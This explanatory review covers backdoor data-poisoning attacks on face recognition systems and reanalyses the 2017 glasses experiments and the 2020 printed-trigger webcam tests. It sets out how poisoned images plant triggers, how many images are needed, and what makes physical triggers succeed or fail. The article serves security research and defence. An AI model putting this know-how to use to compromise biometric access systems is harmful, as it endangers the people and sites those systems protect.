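# Physical-world backdoor attacks on face recognition, and what simulating physical conditions during training changes

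## How a poisoned training set can hide a trigger in a face recognition system

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern or object, the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose beforehand. In face recognition, the trigger might be a pair of glasses or a sticker. The attacker usually chooses one person, the target identity, and the model recognises anyone who shows the trigger as that person. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, mostly with triggers edited into image files. A working face recognition system gets its images from a camera, and a backdoor that works on edited files may not work on camera images.

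Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding images that show the trigger but are labeled with the wrong name. The steps between the camera and the decision explain why this works and where it might fail.

### From the camera to a match

Suppose a woman who is new to the system walks up to a door with a camera above it. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, describes the steps that follow. The camera records a scene in which her face may be anywhere and any size. A neural network called the detector outputs a box around the face and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes. Alignment then rotates, scales and crops the picture to a square with the face in a standard position. In the study's setup, the eyes are always a third of the way down the square, at 30% and 70% of its width.

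Another network checks liveness, meaning whether the face belongs to a living person or appears in a printed photo or replayed video. If the face passes, a further network, the feature extractor, receives it as a 112 by 112 pixel image and turns it into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. Training has set this network's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that embeddings lie close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. Finally, a matcher compares the new embedding with those the system stored when people enrolled.

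The comparison gives one number, commonly the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system accepts a match if the similarity is above a threshold. It may compare the visitor with one claimed identity or search through everyone enrolled. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that a search always finds a most similar enrolled face, even if the visitor has never enrolled. Only the threshold then prevents the system from identifying the visitor as that person. Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more people who did enrol.

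### Closed-set classifiers and open-set recognition

The system at the door performs open-set recognition, which means it compares embeddings and can handle people who were not in its training data. Most early backdoor studies used a simpler closed-set classifier, which has a fixed list of people, assigns each of them a probability for every picture, and outputs the most probable name. It has no enrolment and normally no threshold, so a stranger gets the name of whoever on the list fits best. To add a new colleague, the operator has to retrain at least part of the network.

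Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, observe that most published work on backdoors in face recognition takes the closed-set approach, which Le Roux and colleagues call unrealistic. The objection is serious because the target identity in a closed-set classifier is one of the model's outputs, so false labels in the training data can teach the model to produce it. An open-set model has no output for a person who enrols after training, so a backdoor has to shift the embedding instead.

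Unnervik and colleagues illustrate such a shift with pictures of two actors, Rowan Atkinson and Bruce Lee, and a checkerboard trigger. Their example uses distances, so a small number means a good match, and the system accepts any distance under 0.25.

| Picture presented | Distance to a picture of Atkinson | Distance to a picture of Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Lee | 1.32 | 0.09 |
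| Lee with the trigger | 0.19 | 0.87 |

With the checkerboard, Lee passes as Atkinson and no longer as himself. This rule works for only one impostor and one victim, both chosen before training, so it is not yet a trigger that strangers could use. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for closed-set classifiers do poorly in open-set recognition. Researchers began to study attacks on whole pipelines as a separate subject only in 2025. The high success rates in the early studies therefore apply mainly to closed-set classifiers.

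### How poisoning creates the rule

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a small pattern to some of the training images, changed their labels, and trained a network on the mixture. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) credits them with the first backdoor poisoning attack.

In an invented example, a small office has 45 ordinary photos of each of four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, to train a closed-set face classifier. An attacker adds 20 photos of Ben, Chloe and Dev in a green hat, all labeled "Ana". Nobody wears a hat in the other 180 photos.

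Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The left-hand sum runs over the n clean images $x_i$ with their true names $y_i$, and the right-hand sum over the m poisoned images $x'_j$, all of which carry the target label $y_t$. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. If the model gives "Ana" a probability of 1% for a picture of Ben in the hat, that picture adds 4.6 to the total; at 90% it adds only 0.1. Training changes the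 weights step by step to reduce the total. The training program has no record of which images came from the attacker, so it treats both sums the same way.

There are two ways to reduce the attack loss. The network could memorise the 20 pictures one at a time, or it could respond to the hat. Ben's face is no help, since in 45 other photos the same face goes with the name "Ben". The hat is in every poisoned image and in no clean one. A single feature thus accounts for all 20 false labels, and using it costs nothing on the clean images. Telling Ben from Dev is much harder, because it takes features that survive changes of expression, light and angle. In this sense the trigger is a short route to a low loss. (The rule may also be cruder than the attacker intended. Nothing in these 200 photos distinguishes a green hat from a blue one.)

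Experiments give this account good support, although most used pictures of everyday objects with triggers edited in. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, attached a side branch of only two layers to a deeper network and trained both together. Early in training, the shallow branch was better than the deep one at producing the attacker's label and worse at classifying clean images, as one would expect if very few layers are enough to learn the trigger.

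Models usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, attributes this to poisoned images all pushing the weights towards the same class, while clean images push them in many directions. But in some of its runs with the original BadNets trigger, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly than on clean ones, and the model had still learned the backdoor well by the end.

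Gu and colleagues also looked for the rule inside their networks. In a model that reads handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a model for traffic signs, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. They suggest the models differ because signs, and the triggers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its trigger detector over several layers.

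### What the studies measure

The *poisoning rate*, which Wenger and colleagues call the injection rate, is the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images. In the office it is 20 / 200, or 10%. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' definition the attacker alters existing images. This difference slightly changes the rate, because copies equal to 10% of the original set make up 9.1% of the enlarged one.

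*Clean accuracy* is the share of test images without the trigger that the model recognises correctly. If the model correctly identifies 39 of 40 new photos without hats, clean accuracy is 97.5%. The *attack success rate* is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target identity. If the model labels 27 of 30 new photos of Ben, Chloe and Dev in the green hat as "Ana", the attack success rate is 90%.

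That last figure should leave out pictures of Ana herself, which would count as successes even for a model without a backdoor. In a test with ten volunteers, Wenger and colleagues report an attack success rate of 10% for models without a backdoor, about what chance would give with ten possible targets. Open-set recognition has no label to count, so Le Roux and colleagues count pairs of different people, both showing the trigger, whom the system accepts as the same person.

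A customer who tests a model on ordinary images is unlikely to notice a backdoor that barely changes the model's accuracy on them. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image as the trigger and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error on images without the pixel rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while in every combination the model gave the false digit for more than 99.9% of the images with the pixel.

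### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. This training-control attacker can change the learning settings or even set the weights by hand, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust the settings before training would converge. A data-only attacker can only add or alter training images. Wenger and colleagues assume this weaker attacker, who has no other influence on training and doesn't know the model's weights or architecture.

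In the survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) connect what an attacker can control with ordinary business arrangements. Someone who publishes a dataset controls only the data. A company that trains models for customers also controls the training schedule, and a supplier of finished models controls nearly everything except what the customer does with incoming images.

An attacker who can only supply data can hand over images that are already tilted or darkened, but cannot make the victim's training program apply a new random tilt to each image on every pass through the data. A result that depends on these repeated random changes is evidence about a stronger attacker, one who can also influence how the training program runs.

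Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which alter only the input at test time. In an adversarial attack, the model's training has not been tampered with, and the attacker searches for a change to the image that exploits a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues liken these weaknesses to bugs in a non-malicious model. In an unpoisoned office system, the green hat would do nothing special, so an adversarial attacker would have to compute a pattern to print on it. Poisoning lets the attacker use almost any hat from a shop, but NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the test data.

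### When the trigger passes through a camera

In a laboratory, the experimenter can easily edit the trigger into the test files. Wenger and colleagues object that such a digital trigger requires access to the system's image processing while it is running. A person at a door has no such access and can only wear or hold a physical trigger.

A digital trigger can also have the same pixels in the same place every time, which makes it as easy as possible for the model to learn. A real hat looks larger or smaller depending on distance, tilts with the head, changes colour under different lamps, and may blur. Alignment then rescales it along with the face, and the crop may cut most of it off. Li, Koren and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, or else the attack becomes ineffective or needs far more poisoned images. They also trained without data augmentation (the routine practice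 of randomly altering training images) because they held that it hinders backdoors. Both points give reason to doubt that a model trained on digitally edited images would respond to a real object in front of a camera.

Gu and colleagues tested once whether a trigger edited into training images would also work as a real object. They trained a traffic-sign model on pictures with a yellow square edited in, scaled to the size of the sign but not matched to its angle. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the edited square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the transfer can happen, but one photograph can't show how often it does, and a flat, rigid sign is an easier surface than a face. A first test with glasses worn on the face followed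 in the same year. How often does a face recognition model still output the target identity when the trigger is a real object photographed by a camera, and what do the poisoned training images have to look like for that to happen?

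## Real glasses as the trigger: the first photo test, 2017

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, photographed five friends wearing real glasses and tested whether a face classifier with a backdoor would misidentify them as someone else. It did so in every photo of some friends, but only occasionally for others. The success rate in the paper's abstract, above 90% with around 50 poisoned images, was measured on test images with the glasses edited in. The camera results are weaker and come from 50 photos.

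### An insider with a few images

Chen and colleagues imagined a company that replaces its entry badges with face recognition, and an attacker on the team that collects the training photos. The attacker can only add a few images to the training set, doesn't know the model's architecture or weights, and hasn't seen any of the other training images. Chen and colleagues wrote that most earlier work on poisoning assumed control of a large part of the training set, such as 20%, which they considered impractical for systems that need tens of thousands of images.

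The training data came from YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of video frames with the faces in a standard position. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. To imitate an attacker with no access to the victim's data, they made the poisoned images from frames kept out of training and testing. The imitation is imperfect because the attacker's faces still came from the same collection.

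They attacked two closed-set classifiers, each choosing among the same 1,283 names. DeepID, a nine-layer network that takes images of 47 by 55 pixels, was trained entirely on the poisoned training set. Without poisoning, its clean accuracy was 97.83%. VGG-Face has 38 layers and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first 37 layers kept the weights that other researchers had obtained from 2.6 million photos, and only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data. VGG-Face thus represents the case of a defender who has plenty of clean photos from elsewhere. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the target identity a probability above 85%, which is stricter than requiring the target to be the most probable name.

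### Results with edited images

The smallest attack used a single photo of one person as the trigger. Chen and colleagues made five copies of it, added random noise of at most 5 brightness levels out of 255 to each pixel, and labelled the copies as someone else. In each of ten repetitions, DeepID assigned the original photo and 20 new noisy copies to the target identity. They later repeated this with each of the 50 camera photos as the trigger and again had 100% success. However, the test images in each attack were altered copies of one file. A new photo of the same person would differ from that file by far more than five brightness levels, so these results don't show that the person could walk up to a camera and be accepted.

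For a trigger that anyone could wear, the researchers took pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses from the internet and pasted them onto faces in three sizes. With the medium size, 57 poisoned images (roughly one in 10,000 training images) made the attack succeed on around 90% of test images with the same glasses edited in. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

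Glasses pasted on like this are easy to see, so Chen and colleagues also tried a faint version. In each poisoned image they replaced every pixel $x$ under the glasses with $0.2k + 0.8x$, where $k$ is the matching pixel in the picture of the glasses. The test images still had solid glasses. With the medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were again enough for an attack success rate above 90%. With the black frames, the rate was only 7.25% for 57 images of the large pair and 22.13% for 115 images of the medium pair. It took 577 images for every pattern to pass 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. The faint glasses worked less well against VGG-Face, where it took 1,154 images with the medium purple sunglasses to reach 95.12%.

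Chen and colleagues also tested glasses other than those in the poisoned images, and these never produced the target identity. They take this to mean that only someone who knows the right pair can use the backdoor. A later experiment with the same dataset and the DeepID architecture gives reason to doubt this. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) trained 50 networks, each with a backdoor for one edited-in accessory, such as a hat or a pair of sunglasses. They then searched a second collection of 50 accessories, similar but not identical to the first. In 92% of the networks, the object the search returned made the network classify more than 80% of the images as the target identity.

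Raj and colleagues had an advantage because their search also chose the size and position at which each object worked best. Still, the zero Chen and colleagues report seems specific to the pairs they tried. Their poisoned data did not train the network to reject a similar pair, just as nothing in the office example trained the model to distinguish a green hat from a blue one.

### Fifty photographs

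For the camera test, the five friends wore black sunglasses and then red-framed reading glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed each person in each pair from five angles and did not edit any of the 50 photos.

They trained a separate model for each combination of person and pair of glasses. To test Person 1 in the sunglasses, for example, they labeled the 20 sunglasses photos of the other four people with the target's name and added them to the training set. They also added between 0 and 180 images of YouTube faces with a faint picture of the same sunglasses overlaid. They then tested the trained model on the five photos of Person 1 in the sunglasses. This leave-one-out design is the best feature of the experiment. The single-photo attack had already shown that five images can tie a face to a false name, so a model trained on photos of Person 1 might have responded to the face instead of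 the glasses.

Chen and colleagues found that the attacker had to combine real photos with edited ones. All their published curves start from the 20 real photos, so they show the effect of adding edited images but not how edited images perform alone. Wenger and colleagues later found that edited images alone can be enough for sunglasses and a bandana. If real photos are necessary, the insider's job is harder and more conspicuous, because someone has to photograph several people in the actual glasses and file all the pictures under another employee's name. The glasses are also visible in those photos, since the faint blending hides them only in the edited images.

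Each wearer had five test photos per pair, so the published percentages convert into counts:

| Model | Real glasses | Edited glasses in the training set | Wearer | Poisoned images in total | Test photos that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID | Sunglasses | Faint | Persons 2 and 3 | 40 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepID | Sunglasses | Faint | Persons 1, 4 and 5 | 200 | 4 of 5 at most |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Faint | Every wearer | 80 | At least 1 of 5 |
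| DeepID | Reading glasses | Solid | Person 4 | 200 | 2 of 5 |
| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | None | Person 5 | 20 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | Solid | Person 4 | 40 | 4 of 5 |

On DeepID, the reading glasses again did worse than the sunglasses. Solid edited glasses worked better than faint ones and needed fewer images, so faint blending probably explains some of the failures, though clearly not Person 4's.

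The clean photos behind VGG-Face gave it no visible protection in this test. With faint edited glasses, the attack using Person 5 in reading glasses stayed below 100% on DeepID even after 200 poisoned images, while on VGG-Face the 20 real photos were enough for the attack to work with all five people. This is odd, because VGG-Face had resisted the faint sunglasses in edited images much better than DeepID had. Resolution may partly explain the difference. DeepID's images were 47 pixels wide, so a thin frame was perhaps one pixel across, while VGG-Face's had more than four times as many pixels in each direction. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and a difference of a few photos may not need an explanation.

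The same caution applies to the differences between wearers. Each person was tested on a separate network, trained on photos of a different set of four people. Persons 2 and 3 may have had faces that suited the attack, or their results may reflect chance variation in the photos or training runs. Five photos per person aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The design also has a gap, because every camera photo in the training set was labeled as the target, while all the other images started out as YouTube frames. A network could have learned to predict the target whenever a picture looked like one of these camera photos, with or without the glasses. A photo of one of the friends without glasses would test this, but all 50 photos show glasses. Chen and colleagues report that the wrong glasses still had no effect, but they don't say whether they tested this with photographs.

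The best evidence that the glasses mattered is that the edited images helped the attack. Those images had YouTube faces and backgrounds, so they are unlikely to have taught the network to recognise a snapshot. This argument doesn't apply to Person 5 on VGG-Face, where the attack's success came entirely from the 20 real photos.

### One photo in five

The reading glasses were the harder case. With 80 poisoned images, the attack on DeepID reached a success rate of at least 20% for every wearer. Chen and colleagues infer that, for any person, the backdoor works from at least one angle, and conclude that such attacks severely threaten security-sensitive systems.

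With five photos per person, a 20% success rate means one photo worked. One success is still a fair sign that the backdoor can work through a camera, subject to the doubt about snapshots. The model had 1,283 possible identities, and a success required more than 85% confidence in the target, so it would almost never have happened by chance.

One success in five photos is a nearly useless estimate of how often the attack works. If the photos were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. Even five successes in five would be consistent with any rate above 48%. The angles were also chosen deliberately, not sampled from the ways people approach a camera. Because there was only one photo per angle, "at least one angle" means that one photo worked, and a second photo from the same angle might have failed.

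A dependable 20% would indeed be serious. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which deal with logging in to online services, allow a biometric system at most one false match in 10,000 for impostors who make no special effort. For deliberate attacks with a fake, such as a copy of the user's face, testing should show that the system accepts fewer than 7%. The guidelines also allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system detects fakes well enough, before it has to impose a delay. Someone with a 20% chance on every attempt would get in within five attempts 67% of the time. That calculation assumes independent attempts, which is unrealistic for one person in one pair of glasses. An attacker who had found a reliable angle could do better, and one without such an angle might fail every time. (NIST also requires a physical device, such as a security key, alongside the biometric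 check, so a system that follows the guidelines wouldn't let anyone in on the strength of a face alone.)

Certification tests show roughly how much evidence a claim about such rates needs. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies biometric products under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A laboratory enrols 15 people and makes ten attempts against each with every type of fake. To meet the 7% limit, the system may accept no more than 10 of the 150 attempts with each type. Chen and colleagues had 25 photos for each pair of glasses, spread over five separately trained networks. One wearer's success rate could only be a multiple of 20%, so their test couldn't have distinguished a system that meets the 7% limit from one that narrowly misses it.

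Wenger and colleagues, who later tested seven objects on ten volunteers, describe the 2017 test results as "mixed" and the image set as small. That is a better summary than "severe threat". The test gives good reason to think that a real pair of glasses can activate a backdoor on a face the model has never seen, but it gives very little idea of how often this happens.

### Photos from the side

Some of the photos were taken from such an extreme angle that almost nothing but the side of the glasses is visible. Chen and colleagues report that the attack can work even with these photos, and conclude that it is resilient to camera direction. The side views do show that the attack didn't always require the whole front of the glasses to be visible.

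The test showed that the backdoor carried over from four people to a fifth, but not whether it works at new angles. The 20 real photos in the training set also showed the other four people from five angles, so a side view of Person 1 probably had close counterparts among them. To test an unfamiliar angle, Chen and colleagues would have had to leave out an angle as well as a person. They don't give success rates by angle, so it is unclear how many of the side views worked. They also describe varying only the angle, so distance, lighting and blur remained untested.

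The side views may also explain why DeepID needed real photos. In the edited images, the glasses were a flat picture pasted on regardless of which way the face was turned. The 20 real photos were the only training images in which the glasses turned with the head.

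## A printed trigger held up to a webcam, 2020

Printing, lighting, angle and distance can all change a trigger at once, so the 2017 photos couldn't show which difference between an edited image and a photograph weakens a backdoor. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested some of these changes separately by altering the trigger in one way at a time on a face classifier that already had a backdoor. They then asked eight volunteers to hold a printed trigger up to a webcam. The printed trigger worked about as often as a digital one in the same place. Moving, shrinking or covering the trigger weakened the backdoor, even when the trigger was digital.

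### From the printer to the model

An attacker might print a colourful square 10 centimetres wide and hold it beside their face, half a metre from a camera. The image first degrades in printing, because the printer can't reproduce every colour in the file. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested.

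Even an expensive printer doesn't reproduce a digital pattern exactly. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between a digital pattern and a photo of its print. That figure counts even a difference of one brightness level, so it is a poor measure of how much the picture changed. The largest change in any one pixel averaged 221 levels out of 255, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also cause a change that large.

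The camera then records the square with a limited number of pixels. Its width in the photo is

$$w = \frac{fL}{d}$$

where $L$ is the real width, $d$ the distance and $f$ the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, the square is 200 pixels wide at half a metre and 100 pixels wide at one metre. Any detail too fine for those pixels blurs into an average. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same loss when software resizes a picture: neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns disappear.

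Turning the card 60 degrees away from the camera roughly halves its apparent width and makes the nearer edge look taller than the farther one. A warm lamp shifts the colours, a shadow darkens part of the pattern, and glare on glossy paper can leave a white patch. Fingers or hair may cover a corner.

Biton and colleagues photographed a still scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions, using three cameras, and about 78% of the pixels changed from one photo to the next, counting even the smallest changes. Many cameras also reduce noise and compress the picture. The common JPEG format divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the variation within each block only approximately. *FIDA* (2026), a study of backdoors in face recognition, notes that compression, motion blur and noise reduction tend to remove or distort fine patterns. Cameras differ in this processing, and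 *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which those differences strongly affected printed attacks.

Alignment cancels part of the effect of distance. If the attacker steps back with the card beside their face, both shrink together, and rescaling restores their size but not the lost detail. A card nearer to the camera than the face will look too large, and the crop will cut off a card that is too far to the side.

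Most of these measurements come from research on adversarial patches, adversarial examples in the form of a printed pattern. Printing can remove most of their effect. In Biton and colleagues' tests, object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 in objects without a patch and 0.66 when the researchers edited a patch into the image. When they printed the same patches and stuck them on the objects, average confidence was 0.90. A backdoor might survive printing better, because the model was trained to respond to the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme knew of no earlier study that had measured this.

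### One change at a time

The model came from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018). Liu and colleagues had retrained part of VGG-Face, the network Chen and colleagues also used, so that a coloured square in the picture made it output a target identity. The retrained model still chose from the original 2,622 people. Liu and colleagues assumed a training-control attacker who downloads a finished model, retrains it and passes it on. They designed the square to activate particular neurons strongly, because arbitrary logos had worked badly in their tests. Pasquini and Böhme were therefore studying a strong backdoor, planted by an attacker with much more control than the insider of 2017.

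The trigger was large: Liu and colleagues' standard size was 7% of the image, or a square about 59 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Pasquini and Böhme blended it into each test photo, making each pixel under the square 70% trigger and 30% original picture. They used 2,622 photos, one of each person on the model's list. Without the trigger, the model recognised about 75% of them correctly, three percentage points fewer than the original VGG-Face. With the trigger in its usual place, it assigned 89% to the target identity and still recognised 10% correctly. On 1,000 photos of people who weren't on the list, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, perhaps because those faces had no features familiar to the model that could outweigh the trigger.

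Pasquini and Böhme then applied 18 kinds of change to the square, each at a range of strengths, before blending it into the photos. They left the faces unaltered, which isolates the effect of changing the trigger, although a real camera alters the face as well.

| Change to the trigger | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Moving it | Fell overall, with small peaks at multiples of 8 pixels; rose for shifts towards the centre of the image |
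| Shrinking or enlarging it | Fell much more for shrinking |
| Covering part of it | Fell most when the upper-left or inner part was missing |
| Rotating or slanting it | Fell about equally in both directions |
| Making it brighter or darker | Fell about equally in both directions |
| Raising its contrast or making it more solid | Rose |
| Changing its sharpness | Hardly changed |

Pasquini and Böhme identify misplacement and partial covering as the main limits on the attack. They also describe the backdoor as somewhat robust, because every change that brought the success rate below 50% was visible. But a person at a camera can easily make errors of that size, such as holding a card a few centimetres too far to the left.

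The difference between shrinking and enlarging has at least two plausible causes. A smaller square has fewer pixels, so neighbouring colours mix and some of the pattern is lost, as Bagley and colleagues describe. It also covers less of the image. Liu and colleagues had trained separate models with squares of different sizes, and the success rate on familiar faces was 71.5% for a square covering 4% of the image, 98.8% for 7% and 100% for 10%. Each model was tested with the same size of square it was trained on, so a small trigger seems to be a weaker signal even when it matches the training images exactly.

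The upper-left part may be especially important only in this trigger, perhaps because of the pattern itself or what that corner covers in the photo. Pasquini and Böhme repeated the tests on an age-estimation model that Liu and colleagues had given a backdoor with a different square. In that model, covering any part of the square had about the same effect as covering another part of equal area.

Sharpness is easier to explain, at least tentatively. Pasquini and Böhme point out that software sharpens a picture by combining neighbouring pixels in fixed proportions. The first layers of the network do a similar calculation, so they may be able to neutralise the change, but Pasquini and Böhme didn't test this guess.

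### Peaks at every eighth pixel

When Pasquini and Böhme shifted the square, the success rate peaked at the original position and at shifts of 8, 16 and further multiples of 8 pixels. They suggest that JPEG compression might be responsible, since its blocks are 8 pixels wide. The square's usual position is one pixel off the block grid in each direction, and the peaks occur where it has that same offset.

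Another of their experiments makes this explanation less likely. They had saved every test image as a JPEG after adding the trigger, and they repeated all the tests without that step. The success rate never changed by more than 0.019, and it was usually slightly higher without the compression. Compressing the finished test images could therefore have caused the peaks only if the peaks were very small. Compression during the original retraining might still have played a part.

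The network's own structure could also explain the spacing of the peaks without any compression, though Pasquini and Böhme don't discuss this. VGG-Face repeatedly halves the resolution of its internal picture. After three halvings, one step on the internal grid corresponds to eight pixels of the input, so a square that moves by eight pixels produces nearly the same pattern one step further along. A shift of four pixels puts the square between two steps and changes the pattern. This explanation would need its own test. The peaks hardly matter to an attacker with a real card, because nobody can hold a card steady to within a pixel.

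### Errors that fall on the target

Even when the trigger was damaged, the model gave nearly every photo either the right name or the target's, out of 2,622 possible names. This held for every kind and strength of change.

The model even made this error on photos without a trigger. Pasquini and Böhme sorted the clean photos by how much of the face the square would have covered in its usual position:

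| Where the square would have been | Original model: correct | Backdoored model: correct | Backdoored model: target identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the face | 54% | 48% | 32% |
| Over the edge of the face | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| Over the edge and the mouth | 97% | 91% | 6% |

The photos in the top row tend to show smaller faces, which the original VGG-Face already recognised poorly. The original model assigned none of these photos to the target, so the poisoning must have caused that error. Pasquini and Böhme conclude that when the model was already misclassifying a face, the poisoning pushed its prediction towards the target.

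An overall accuracy of 75% implies that around 40% of the photos were in the top row, and therefore that the model assigned roughly 15% of all clean photos to the target, compared with 0.04% for random guessing. An attack success rate of 15% on these photos is thus no evidence that a damaged trigger still works. The age model is a more extreme case, with an attack success rate below 85% when the trigger was intact and still above 40% when it was completely covered, so almost half of its apparent success did not depend on the trigger.

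Later work found similar errors in other poisoned models. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported that when researchers altered test images slightly to cause mistakes, models trained on poisoned data tended to label those images as the target class. Poisoning adds training examples of the target class, which could make that class a more likely answer, but this imbalance alone doesn't explain the errors. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) used a poisoned training set with 7,250 images labelled as the target and 4,750 for each other class. When researchers disturbed the model's neurons, it assigned far more clean images to the target than an unpoisoned model trained on equally unbalanced data did.

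Pasquini and Böhme suggest that this bias could help detect a backdoor. An operator could check whether one name appears suspiciously often among the model's wrong answers. However, a normal result wouldn't prove the model is safe, because the models in *Handcrafted Backdoors* whose weights the attacker had changed directly, without poisoning, didn't show the bias.

### Eight volunteers and a red frame

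For the webcam test, Pasquini and Böhme printed the square at several resolutions, mounted the prints on a rigid backing and attached a handle. Eight volunteers, none of them on the model's list, took part in different places and under different lighting.

Each volunteer first took a photo without the card. The researchers edited the digital square into this photo in various positions, sizes and rotations. The volunteer then watched the live webcam picture and moved the card until it matched a red frame marking one of those placements. This gave pairs of images with the same person and placement, one with an edited square and one with a real card. Comparing such pairs isolates the effect of printing and photographing a trigger much better than comparing different people or sessions.

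The printed and digital squares had similar attack success rates when averaged over the volunteers and the strengths of each change. The model's confidence in its answer was usually lower for the printed square, but the difference varied between people. For one volunteer, there was a difference even with the square in the standard position, while for another, the two confidences matched there and diverged as the square moved further away.

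Pasquini and Böhme accepted whichever name was most probable, even if its probability was low, whereas Chen and colleagues had required a probability above 85%. Under a rule like that, the print would probably have done worse than the digital square because it produced lower-confidence predictions.

A real card also had the advantage of hiding whatever was behind it, while the digital square let 30% of the photo show through. A more opaque square had raised the success rate in the digital tests, so the card's opacity may have made up for some of the colour it lost in printing. Similar success rates therefore don't rule out that printing and photographing the square made it less effective.

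Pasquini and Böhme also don't report how the model classified the volunteers' photos without the card. Because the volunteers weren't on the list, the model could only misclassify them, and when it was wrong it tended to pick the target. Some successes might therefore have happened without any trigger. The 2017 test had a similar gap. The missing results make the success rates harder to interpret, but they don't undermine the finding that the printed and digital squares behaved alike.

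The test was also easier than a real attack in two respects. The red frame showed the volunteers exactly where to hold the card, which a door camera normally doesn't do. The procedure also had no separate alignment step, so the card's position on the screen determined its position in the model's input. In a complete system, its position relative to the face would matter instead. The volunteers moved, rotated and resized the square as it appeared on the screen, but didn't deliberately turn it away from the camera or cover part of it, so the evidence about covering comes only from edited images.

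### Position mattered more than printing

With this backdoor, a printed square in the right place worked about as well as a digital one. Even a digital square with perfect colours lost much of its effect when it was too small, partly covered or far enough out of place. Imperfect printing therefore didn't explain why the trigger failed in front of a camera, although work on adversarial patches might suggest that it would. An experiment that compares digital and physical triggers can easily confuse the effects of printing and placement, because a digital trigger is usually also in exactly the right place.

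Two other experiments suggest that a backdoor doesn't need an exact copy of its trigger. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, created effective substitutes without knowing the original trigger, using colours or cropped pieces from images they had computed with the model. In an example from Raj and colleagues, a network had a backdoor triggered by a combination of two accessories, and substitutes in slightly different colours still produced the target identity in 99.68% of images. Both experiments used edited images, so they support the idea that a backdoor can tolerate changes in colour and pattern, but not that it will still work when the trigger is seen through a camera.

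It is less clear how far the webcam result applies to other triggers. Pasquini and Böhme say their main limitation is that they studied only a few, powerful backdoored models. All their face recognition results come from one model and one square trigger, which was large and designed specifically for that model. A faint or finely detailed trigger would probably lose more in printing. In experiments published in 2021, moving a much smaller trigger by a few pixels could be enough to disable it.

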